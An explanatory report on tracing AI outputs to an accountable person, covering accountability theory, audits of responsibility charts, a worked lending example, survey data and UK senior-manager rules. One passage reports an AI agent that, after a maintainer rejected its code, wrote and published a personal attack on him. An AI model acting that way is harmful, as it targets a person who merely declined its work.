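# Accountability chains in AI deployment: tracing an output to a person who can answer for it

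## What an accountability chain is

An accountability chain traces an AI system's output, such as a refused loan or a faulty medical summary, back through the system and the decision to use it to a person who must answer for it. The problem of finding that person is older than AI, because a ministry or company can do harm even when everyone inside it can truthfully show that their own part was small. AI systems add to the problem because outside suppliers often build large parts of them and nobody chooses each output.

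In a hypothetical case, a city council buys an AI system that flags suspicious housing benefit claims, and council staff suspend payments on the flagged claims. One claimant wrongly loses her payment and falls behind on her rent.

### Doing the work, answering, paying and deserving blame

Several people are connected to her lost payment in different ways. Responsibility, in the narrow sense used in organisation charts, means doing a task. The analyst who chose the score at which the system flags a claim was responsible in this sense, and so was the caseworker who suspended the payment. Accountability means having to explain and justify what happened and to bear consequences for it. That might fall to the head of the benefits service, who decided that the council would use the system. Liability means owing compensation, and the council as a legal body might owe it even if no employee did anything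 wrong. Blame depends on fault. An analyst who knew that the score was too low and kept quiet deserves some blame, but it may be that nobody was at fault.

Organisations use RACI charts to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. These charts separate responsibility for a task from accountability, and have no category for liability or blame. Philosophers often use "responsibility" more broadly, to include blame. The word has this broader sense in "responsibility gap", the term for a harm for which no human seems responsible.

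The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often conflate responsibility with liability. Focusing only on who must pay hides other problems. The council's insurer could compensate the claimant in full without anyone explaining why the payment stopped, and the system could go on flagging other people at the same score.

### An actor and a forum

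Much recent work on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of this definition excludes something that organisations like to count as accountability. The actor must be obliged to explain itself to a particular forum, so a press release does not qualify. The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and to reach a verdict, which can be favourable. The actor must also face possible consequences. Scholars have disputed whether this last element belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because, he argues, the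 possibility of sanctions separates being called to account from merely providing information. He counts fines and forced resignations as consequences, but also vetoes and the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything, but parliament can take up the ombudsman's findings and put pressure on a minister.

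Transparency does not meet this definition, because the council could publish full documentation of its system without anyone in particular having to read it or ask about it. Control is also partly outside the definition. Orders, budgets and regulations steer conduct beforehand, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterward, though people who expect to face questions tend to adjust in advance. An approval process before launch is therefore a form of control, and it becomes part of accountability once somebody has to justify the approval later.

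In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read Bovens as leaving open four details that any real arrangement must specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They add a moral requirement missing from his definition, that the people harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

### The links in order

For the claimant, the chain would run like this:

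1. The output: the flag on her claim, on a given date, with the information that produced it.
2. The system version: the model, settings and flagging score in use that day. After an update the same claim might have passed.
3. The decision to deploy: the act of allowing that version for that purpose, here for suspending payments and not merely for listing claims that deserve a second look.
4. The person with authority: someone who could have refused, changed or stopped this use, and still can.
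5. The forum: the elected councillors, an ombudsman or a court, any of which can require that person to explain.

Bovens describes parliamentary systems as having the same shape. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs in the opposite direction. Everyone between the two ends is an actor in one relation and a forum in the next. The head of the benefits service likewise answers to a chief executive, who answers to the councillors. The person in the fourth place is the last link on the answering side because the decision about this use was theirs, so they need not be the most senior person in the organisation.

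### Why the last link is a person

Under Bovens's definition, the actor at the end of the chain can be an organisation rather than a person. He notes that courts often prefer this because they then don't have to work out which official did what. An organisation may be enough for compensation, so the case for requiring a person depends on other reasons.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) states that responsibility for what an organisation does must end in humans who have both room for discretion and an aversion to punishment. Policy documents and signed forms can be good links in the chain, since a policy can fix the conditions of use and a form can prove that an approval took place. But the chain cannot end with either, because a document cannot answer questions its writers did not anticipate and cannot be deterred by punishment.

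Committees are a harder case because their members have discretion and something to lose. The difficulty is in establishing what each member decided. Suppose three members vote on two conditions for the benefits system, and under their rules the system goes ahead if both pass.

| | Accurate enough? | Appeals route works? | Would approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
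| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Both conditions pass, so the committee approves a system that two of its three members would have refused. When the councillors ask why, B can say that she voted against the appeals route, C that he doubted the accuracy, and A that she had only one vote in three. Each account is true, but none justifies the approval as a whole. Philosophers call this situation a discursive dilemma.

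The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome even though no member is, which he called the "problem of no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) considered this conclusion hasty and attributed it to method. Their later work nonetheless gives some support to the demand for one decider. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), they showed that in settings like the one in the table, a procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and avoids fragmentation (different people being responsible for different features of the outcome) must be a dictatorship, in which a single agent determines the result. This is a theorem about voting procedures, and reading it as advice on running a council would be a stretch. But it suggests that a committee can rarely supply one person who answers for the entire decision,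 unless somebody adopts the committee's advice as their own.

Bovens allows for an exception, collective accountability, in which a forum may pick any member of a body and hold that member to account for everything the body did. He thinks this can suit small collegiate bodies such as cabinets but is morally crude elsewhere. An AI committee could work this way if each member accepted the consequences of every approval, including the ones they voted against.

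### Many hands, and four barriers in computing

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers are hierarchical (whoever is at the top bears all the responsibility) or collective (everyone shares it), and Thompson argued that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily.

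Naming the head of the benefits service doesn't conflict with Thompson's criteria, because the chain assigns the duty to answer, while those criteria concern moral responsibility. Naming her would repeat the hierarchical answer only if it meant blaming her. Bovens draws a similar distinction. He writes that most public organisations officially call the senior person first, and that this runs into moral objections mainly at the stage of judgement, where a penalty should fit what each individual contributed. The head of service has to appear and explain, but how harshly the councillors should then treat her depends on what she knew and did.

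Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires causation and fault, and that accountable people step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She identified four barriers that keep them from stepping forward. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since revisited these barriers for machine learning.

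When software is the work of "many hands", it is hard to tell who caused a failure. No single person at a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write the modules, the modules depend on other people's systems, and the hardware can also fail. Machine learning adds more contributors, since developers now reuse whole trained models that many people built. Calling errors "bugs" obscures who is at fault, because programmers can present them as a natural hazard of software. This excuse has become more plausible over time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier with a tested accuracy of 94%. Its developers can call each missed cancer an expected error, and if accuracy later drops well below 94%, they can call that a bug too.

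The barrier called "the computer as scapegoat" arises when staff say that the system did it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal role but intended nothing. The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when software firms keep the rights to a product but disclaim its harms in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues argue that these barriers come from how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, not from the nature of software itself. They consider tracing a harm through a pipeline of reused models a technical challenge that people can address.

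### Accountability sinks

Nissenbaum's barriers concern people who fail to take responsibility, while Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, was interested in arrangements that leave nobody to take it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) he called these arrangements accountability sinks, and in an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) he defined one as a mechanism that creates a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". The New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) retells one of his examples. In 1999 the airline KLM discovered that 440 pet squirrels had travelled without the right paperwork, and airport staff followed the process, senseless as it was, and put them into an industrial shredder.

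A modern economy cannot run on individuals taking every decision personally, and sometimes people want a rule to absorb the decision. A judge, for example, should apply the law and leave personal prejudice out of it. Davies distinguishes useful rules from those that help people avoid accountability by looking at communication. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he says that a sink works only if it breaks a link, so that feedback from the person affected cannot change how the system operates. The essay gives the example of a hotel guest whose room is not ready because a distant executive cut the cleaning staff. The clerk can offer a voucher, but the guest cannot reach the executive.

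By this standard, the council's rule that staff suspend whatever the system flags is an ordinary rule if the claimant's complaint can reach someone able to restore her payment and change the flagging score. If the complaint stops with a caseworker who can do neither, the rule is a sink, however many names appear on the chart. Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

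Davies's emphasis differs from Bovens's. He told Salon that what needs rebuilding "is not accountability per se" but the broken feedback link. A council could satisfy Davies by correcting errors promptly without making anyone justify the original decision. It could satisfy Bovens by questioning and then dismissing the head of service, even if it left the flagging score unchanged. The claimant has reason to want both the errors corrected and someone made to answer for the decision.

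### The responsibility gap and its critics

All of these diagnoses assume that some human did, or could have done, something they might answer for. Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the reasoning and extends it to AI agents, systems that take actions of their own. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but responsibility requires control. Neither the developer nor the user of a learning system can predict what it will do, and the system itself lacks legal personhood and intent. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

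Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate problems. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another what they did with the system's help. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution. In an active responsibility gap, those who build and run systems do not recognise a duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed meaningful human control as a remedy, the idea that systems should stay responsive to human reasons. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability.

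Others deny that there is much of a gap. Daniel Tigard argues that existing practices of holding one another responsible can extend to these cases, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits him with a corrective, forward-looking notion of responsibility. Peter Königs asks when the gaps are supposed to occur, and why anyone should worry about them if they do. John Danaher has suggested that some gaps may be a good thing, and a reviewer for Jotwell found his article unsettling to her own work on closing them.

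*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) states the denial more bluntly. It argues that an AI system has no standing to bear even partial responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. The premise seems right, but the conclusion follows only if responsibility is a fixed quantity that someone must always bear. Matthias also thought that the machine could bear no responsibility, but he worried that the humans, lacking control, might bear none either.

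A better reply is that a person, with time to think, decided to let a system with a known rate of unpredictable errors suspend people's rent money. The head of service can explain and defend that decision, even if nobody could have foreseen that the system would flag this particular claimant and nobody can explain the flag. This makes Matthias's argument much weaker as it applies to accountability chains, though it leaves open whether anybody deserves blame for the flag.

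The practical part of the problem remains. Designers, deployers and operators are three large groups, so saying that responsibility stays with them brings back the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how little such a statement can help. An agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had an operator who could have prevented this, but for over a week nobody could identify that operator, so there was no one to question.

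Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They mean effort within an unchanged arrangement, and they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. They drew their 20 conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which one member of the team coded. One condition, nominal responsibility, describes a person who is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. Three passages from the literature and three from the interviews support it, compared with 25 and 23 for the spreading of accountability within an organisation. They say that these counts show how well grounded a condition is in their material, not how common it is in practice.

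## Checking a chart for chains that stop short of a person

An organisation that wants to know who answers for an AI system usually starts with a chart it already has. This is often a RACI chart, which assigns people to tasks, or a three lines model, which divides the control of risk among departments. Managers can complete either one without naming anybody who is able to stop the system.

### RACI charts and the three lines

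A RACI chart lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Those consulted give their views beforehand, and those informed hear the result afterwards. The usual rule is one accountable party per task, so that two managers can't each assume the other is handling it.

A committee or an outside company can satisfy that rule, because the format doesn't require the accountable party to be a person. The chart also leaves out two facts that an accountability chain depends on: whether the accountable party can stop the system, and which forum they must explain themselves to. If the forum appears at all, it is often listed under "informed", and someone who merely receives a report may have no right to demand an explanation. The choice of tasks can also hide a gap. If the rows cover only building the model, validating it and training the staff, nobody on the chart is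 accountable for deciding to use the model or for switching it off.

The three lines model is most familiar in banks and insurers. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and take its risks, such as a lending department. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board independently of management. Under this structure, the first line owns its risks, so a lending manager should be accountable for a lending model.

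AI makes it tempting for that manager to defer to the specialists. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes second-line risk functions as so cautious about AI that they may be delaying its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. If a risk team can delay a launch, people could come to treat its clearance as the decision to launch, though the summary doesn't report that this has happened. The lending manager would then say that the risk team cleared the model. The risk team would say that it only checked the model against policy and that the business chose to use it, and the auditors would confirm that everyone followed the procedure. All three lines would have done their jobs, but it would still be unclear who decided to use the model.

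### Seven false endings

A chain has a false ending when tracing it leads to an entry that looks final but is not a person who can act and must answer for the output. The classification below is this report's own and is meant as a working aid. A single chart can contain several of these endings. "Stop authority" here means the power to suspend an AI system without first getting someone else's agreement.

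| Where the chain seems to end | The sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A committee | Asked who decided, people give the date of a meeting. |
| A document | Asked who allowed the use, people send a policy or a completed form. |
| A vacant or shared role | Nobody can say who holds the job today, or two people hold it and each names the other. |
| A person without stop authority | The person explains whose agreement they would need before suspending the system. |
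| A reviewer of single outputs | The reviewer can reverse one result, but the system will treat the next identical case in the same way. |
| A supplier | The answer is another company's name, or "we would raise a ticket". |
| Two bodies that escalate to each other | Anyone who follows the written escalation route comes back to where they started. |

A committee can appear on the chart even though it diffuses a decision among its members. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the regulator pointed to one firm's independent ethics panel, which reviews proposed uses before deployment. It also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. A firm can meet that expectation and still have a panel if the panel advises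 and a senior manager answers for the system.

A completed checklist on an accountability chart shows only that somebody filled it in, and that person may have had no power to refuse. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) acknowledge a standing criticism of ethics checklists, that people who complete the questions believe they have complied with the underlying requirement. Their own checklist is a training tool, which they left incomplete on purpose and have groups argue over. A signed form is harder to judge because it has a name on it. One way to test the signature is to ask the signatory what would have happened if they had disagreed. If they were only certifying that the paperwork was complete, someone else made the decision.

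Vacant roles are probably common, but the available figures don't measure them directly. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. It also cites a 2025 finding from the Wharton School that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. But a worker may not know about a role that exists, and a company with no chief AI officer may still have an accountable manager for every use of AI.

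A person without stop authority is easy to miss, because the chart has a real and current name in the right place. Nguyen and colleagues' "nominal responsibility" describes the same situation. Seniority is a poor guide to stop authority. In a Gartner survey of more than 1,800 executives, reported in ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level*, 54% said their organisation had a head of AI, but 88% said their AI leader was not among the most senior executives. Gartner's Frances Karamouzis thought that whoever coordinates AI did not need a title at that level, and for stopping a system she seems right. A middle manager can have stop authority that a chief AI officer lacks, if the IT department will follow the manager's instruction at two in the morning but the chief AI officer must first persuade the head of lending.

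Reviewers of single outputs have real power only over the case in front of them. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that the executive who approves an AI agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision they are actually able to make. The article proposes starting with a named owner for every important workflow, who has the authority to change or suspend it. Most of the people it quotes are executives at technology companies, so it offers informed opinion and doesn't show that the arrangement works.

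A chart that ends with a supplier also conflicts with the FCA's position, at least for British financial firms. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FCA's examples, says the regulator's consistent message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors.

When two bodies escalate to each other, the loop may not show up on any single chart, since each body's rules look sensible when read alone. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the two sets of rules.

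### Four questions to ask of any chart

The check consists of four questions about one use of AI at a time, in the version now running. A broader question, such as "Who is accountable for AI here?", tends to get an answer too general to test.

1. Who approved this use?
2. Who could have stopped it yesterday without asking anyone?
3. To whom must they explain it?
4. What follows if the explanation fails?

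The answer to each of the first two questions must be a person's name. The second is about yesterday because people asked "who can stop it?" tend to describe the procedure for stopping it. On an ordinary day like yesterday, the committee may not have been sitting and the director may have been on leave, so the answer must name who had the power then. This applies Davies's "fundamental law", which ties accountability to the power to change a decision.

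The person who approved the use of a system should also have the authority to stop it. Others may have that authority too, such as an engineer on night duty who can withdraw a faulty update. But an approver who could not have stopped the system can only explain the original decision, not do anything about its results. An engineer who could have stopped it but never approved it can fairly say that whether to use it was not their decision. If the approver has left the organisation, a successor must have knowingly taken over the approval. Otherwise the chain leads to somebody who no longer works there.

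For the third question, the forum can be a body such as a board committee or a regulator, provided it can require the person to come and explain. The fourth question comes from Bovens's requirement that consequences be possible. One consequence that suits AI is losing the authority to approve further systems. An organisation that relies only on the discomfort of facing the board cannot be sure the person will feel any.

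UK figures suggest that even a large organisation can question its AI systems one by one, or could until recently. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found a median of nine AI uses per firm, with medians of 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks. At an hour for each use, 49 would take one person little more than a week. The firms expected the overall median to rise to 21 within three years, and where staff can set up their own AI agents, finding all the uses may take longer than questioning them. But the firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly material, meaning roughly that a lot depended on them, and those are the ones to begin with.

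### A lender with a complete chart

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to decide 120,000 loan applications a year, or about 330 a day. A supplier built the model and maintains it. The lender's underwriters (the staff who assess loan applications by hand) see only the few cases that the model refers to them, along with any refusals that customers dispute. The lender has this chart:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
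|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model for lending decisions | Data science team | AI Governance Committee | Compliance, legal | Board risk committee |
| Review referred and disputed cases | Underwriters | Head of underwriting | Data science team | Customer service |
| Monitor the model's results | Supplier | AI Governance Committee | Model risk team | Board risk committee |
| Suspend the model | IT operations | AI Governance Committee | Supplier, Model Risk Forum | Customer service |

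Every task in the chart has exactly one accountable party, and no cell is blank. It also has a row for suspending the model, which many charts would lack.

Then a supplier update introduces a fault that makes the model read self-employed applicants' income as zero. They make up 12% of applicants, so the model wrongly assesses about 40 people a day. Complaints reach customer service within two days, but the AI Governance Committee meets monthly and doesn't suspend the model until its next meeting, 25 days after the update. By then the model has refused almost 1,000 people because it read their income as zero. Afterwards the chair of the board risk committee asks the four questions.

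When someone asks who approved this use, the secretary of the AI Governance Committee finds the minutes, which read "approved subject to satisfactory validation". The validation report arrived a month later, and nobody can show that anyone checked it against the condition. Two of the eight members present have since left, and the chair says that her job is to run the meetings.

No one could have stopped the model yesterday without asking someone else. The head of IT operations could have switched it off in minutes, but his procedure requires an instruction from the committee. Between meetings, the committee must refer urgent matters to the Model Risk Forum, which must refer any suspension of a customer-facing model back to the committee. The head of underwriting reversed the refusals of 60 people who complained, but the model went on refusing others for the same reason. The supplier could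 have restored the old version if someone at the lender with the authority to request it had done so.

The board risk committee receives a quarterly report, but nobody has to attend and take questions on it. Nobody can say what happens if an explanation is inadequate, because the lender has no way to penalize a committee and none of its members' job terms mention the model.

The chart contains five of the seven false endings: the committee, the loop between the two bodies, a head of IT operations who has no authority to stop the system, a head of underwriting who controls only single outputs, and a monitoring entry that leads to the supplier. The minutes are nearly a sixth.

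The lender rewrites the chart as follows and adds a column for the forum:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Must explain to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model for lending decisions | Data science team | Maria Costa, director of lending | AI Governance Committee, compliance, legal | IT operations | Board risk committee |
| Review referred and disputed cases | Underwriters | Owen Price, head of underwriting | Data science team | Customer service | Maria Costa |
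| Monitor the model's results | Credit analysts, using the supplier's data | Maria Costa | Model risk team | AI Governance Committee | Board risk committee |
| Suspend the model | IT operations | Maria Costa (Daniel Webb when she is away) | Nobody beforehand | AI Governance Committee, supplier | Board risk committee |

The committee still examines the model and can advise against it. If Costa goes ahead anyway, she has to tell the board risk committee why. Her job terms allow it to withdraw her authority to approve models and reduce her bonus if it rejects her explanation. IT operations now acts at any hour on her instruction, or on Webb's when he is standing in for her. Price's entry has hardly changed, because he was always accountable for the quality of the reviews, and it would have been a mistake to treat him as accountable for the model.

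If the same fault occurred under the new chart and customer service called Costa on the second day, the model would wrongly assess about 80 people instead of almost 1,000. This assumes that customer service knows to call her and that she acts the same afternoon. But stopping the model would send about 330 applications a day to underwriters who normally see a small fraction of that, and every applicant would wait longer. Costa might also stop the model over a false alarm, and then she would have to explain the delays.

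The new chart could also be wrong. If the head of IT operations would in practice call the committee before acting on Costa's instruction, then Costa has no stop authority either, and the lender would learn this only from a live test or a real failure.

### How common the problem is

Several surveys have asked organisations who is accountable for AI, but their questions are much looser than the four above. The most relevant is the Bank of England and FCA's fourth survey of AI in UK financial services, published on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had centralised governance or model-risk forums. Most also had formal accountability structures, in which business leaders and executive management were typically responsible for AI systems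 and their outputs. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that 196 firms responded, that the detailed findings generally draw on 105 full responses, and that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector.

A chain can wrongly stop at a policy or a forum, so the two high percentages are little evidence that it reaches a person. The finding about business leaders and executives is more encouraging, but "executive management" is a group, and the finding doesn't show whether any one member could have stopped a given system yesterday.

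In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI selected having an "accountable person or persons" responsible for the AI framework from a list of 16 governance measures. The executive summary shortened this to "an accountable person". Being responsible for the framework means answering for the rules under which the firm adopts AI, which is different from answering for a particular lending model. When the Bank of England and FCA asked instead about AI uses and their outputs, 72% of firms allocated accountability to executive leadership, 64% to developers and data science teams and 57% to business users. Most firms listed three or more accountable persons or bodies.

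That may well mean several people shared accountability for the same use, but the question covered all of a firm's AI uses together. A bank that named exactly one accountable person for each use, sometimes an executive and sometimes a business manager, would also have ticked several boxes. Some firms may have called their developers accountable when they meant that the developers did the work.

Managers also disagree about who is responsible when AI makes a consequential error. The Wharton School surveyed leaders and employees at US enterprises for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). The press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), gives the sample size as 1,416. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports the views of more than 1,000 business leaders on responsibility for such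 errors. About a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

The respondents worked at different companies, so their answers could split even if every company had a clear rule. But roughly a quarter of these leaders chose a risk team, an answer that the three lines model rules out. A risk team belongs to the second line, which is supposed to challenge the owners of a risk. Others chose the employee using the tool, who is often in the position of a reviewer of single outputs. Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, says that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often reply that they had never thought about who is accountable. His remark appears in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an account of a Bloomberg report in the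 Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

Surveys by consultancies give mixed results on how clearly companies assign responsibility for AI at the most senior level. Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 executives and board members in early 2026. Of these, 32% held the top executives accountable for AI strategy "as a group", 27% pointed to individual business leaders, 22% to the level below the top executives and 17% to the heads of functions (Fortune, 2026). *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) describes a later Pearl Meyer survey, in which 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. A board that is more confident than the executives it oversees may not think to question them about this. KPMG's results for the UK are more favourable. ITPro's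 *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* reports that 39% of organisations gave responsibility for AI to a "named executive" and a further 25% to the chief executive or executive committee. All three surveys concern AI in general, and both consultancies sell advice to the kind of company they surveyed.

The FCA's examples of poor practice are closer to the four questions because they draw partly on its supervision of firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving AI uses, so the first question would have no answer. Others had deployed AI tools before settling who governed them, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. The FCA found that firms that tried to add governance afterwards were left with gaps in accountability, but it did not say how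 many firms this involved.

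## Laws that name a responsible person

Few laws require an organisation to name in advance the individual who will answer if something goes wrong. British financial regulation does, through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which is probably the fullest legal model of an accountability chain that ends in a person. The regime covers nearly everything a financial firm does, including its use of AI.

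The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that senior bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. A chart of responsibilities that ends in a committee still allows that defence. The SMCR started with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct.

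### How the regime attaches a duty to a person

The regulators define a numbered list of senior management functions. SMF4 is the chief risk function, SMF24 is the chief operations function, and SMF18, "other overall responsibility", covers senior people whose area fits no other function. Before someone takes up one of these functions, the firm must normally assess them as fit and proper and the regulator must approve them.

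The firm's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which describes what the senior manager will be responsible for managing. The regulators prescribe certain responsibilities that some senior manager has to hold. The Bank of England notes that one of these is compliance with the rules on outsourcing. Banks, insurers and the larger firms of other kinds also keep a management responsibilities map, a single document showing how the individual statements fit together and who reports to whom. The map can show a gap between two managers' areas that neither manager's statement would show.

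The certification part of the regime covers staff below senior manager level whose jobs could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm has to certify each year that they are fit for the role. The FCA's rules treat approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, or of a change to one, as such a job, so firms already have to identify who approves these algorithms.

The last element is the duty of responsibility, under which a regulator can take action against a senior manager personally. To succeed, the regulator must prove three things:

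1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The senior manager did not take the steps that it would be reasonable to expect of someone in that position, whether to prevent the breach or to stop it continuing.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on senior managers. Under a 2013 law, a senior manager would have been guilty of misconduct whenever the firm broke a rule in their area, unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Critics called this a presumption of guilt, and some lawyers doubted it was compatible with human rights law. The government dropped it before the SMCR began. It had decided to extend the regime to the whole financial sector, including very small firms, for which it considered the reversed burden disproportionate.

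Moving the burden of proof from senior managers to the regulator had a drawback. A manager knows what they read, asked and decided, but a regulator has to reconstruct it from the firm's records years later. Poor records now weaken the regulator's case, whereas under the original rule they would have weakened the manager's. The burden matters more for AI models than for older systems because the firm or its supplier holds much of the evidence about what anyone could have known. However, the original rule would have put honest managers at risk for failing to document sensible conduct, and might have encouraged them to produce paperwork for their own defence.

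The SMCR is clearest on the last two of the four questions to ask of any chart. The forum is a regulator that can demand information, and an inadequate explanation can lead to a fine or a ban from the industry. The SMCR is less clear on who approved this use and who could have stopped it yesterday. A statement of responsibilities might establish that Maria Costa, the lender's director of lending, manages consumer lending, but not that she approved the model version now running or that IT operations would switch it off if she told them to.

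### The fine over TSB's failed migration

The best-documented case of this kind concerns an ordinary IT project. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The customer data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

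Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, held the catch-all SMF18 function. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration programme. He was also responsible for the relationship with the main supplier, SABIS, and was the listed owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. SABIS, which belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB, was to design, build and run the platform, and it relied on other companies to do so.

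About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter referred to confirmations from the other companies, but SABIS had not yet received some of them, and those companies had attached caveats. The PRA described the assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the assurances critically. In a single paragraph of a memo recommending the migration, he attested that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter, which the board never received.

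The PRA also faulted him for failing to have the bank formally reassess SABIS as the project went on. TSB had moved a few services to the new platform early, and each launch had run into problems. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he agreed to settle.

Unlike a person who lacks stop authority, Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the migration the previous year. The PRA accepted that he and TSB never intended to go ahead until everything was ready. It fined him for vouching for a supplier's readiness on weak evidence, not simply because the platform failed. It judged his conduct against "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position, a standard that allows for honest mistakes.

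The PRA's action against Abarca rested on a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business compliant. The duty of responsibility is a separate route to a penalty, though it raises much the same question of whether the manager took reasonable steps. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned what Abarca himself did. The law firm was interested to see whether a future case would hold a senior manager liable for failings by the people below them.

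The fine came five years after the failure, although the documents had named the accountable person from the start. The regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, roughly 600 times as much. For a senior executive, a personal fine of this size probably matters less than the published findings.

### No separate function for AI

Neither regulator has created a senior management function for AI, and both told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that none was needed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus in practice on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, and the chief risk function. But it argues that every senior manager is responsible for AI used in their own area. A manager in charge of credit applications or insurance claims is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the head of IT.

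One advantage of this arrangement is that the person who runs lending answers for the lending model, as they also would under the three lines model. Another is that it avoids a chief AI officer who nominally answers for hundreds of systems that other people decided to use. It works less well when a firm installs one AI tool across many departments, because several senior managers then share the accountability and each may assume that another has examined the tool itself.

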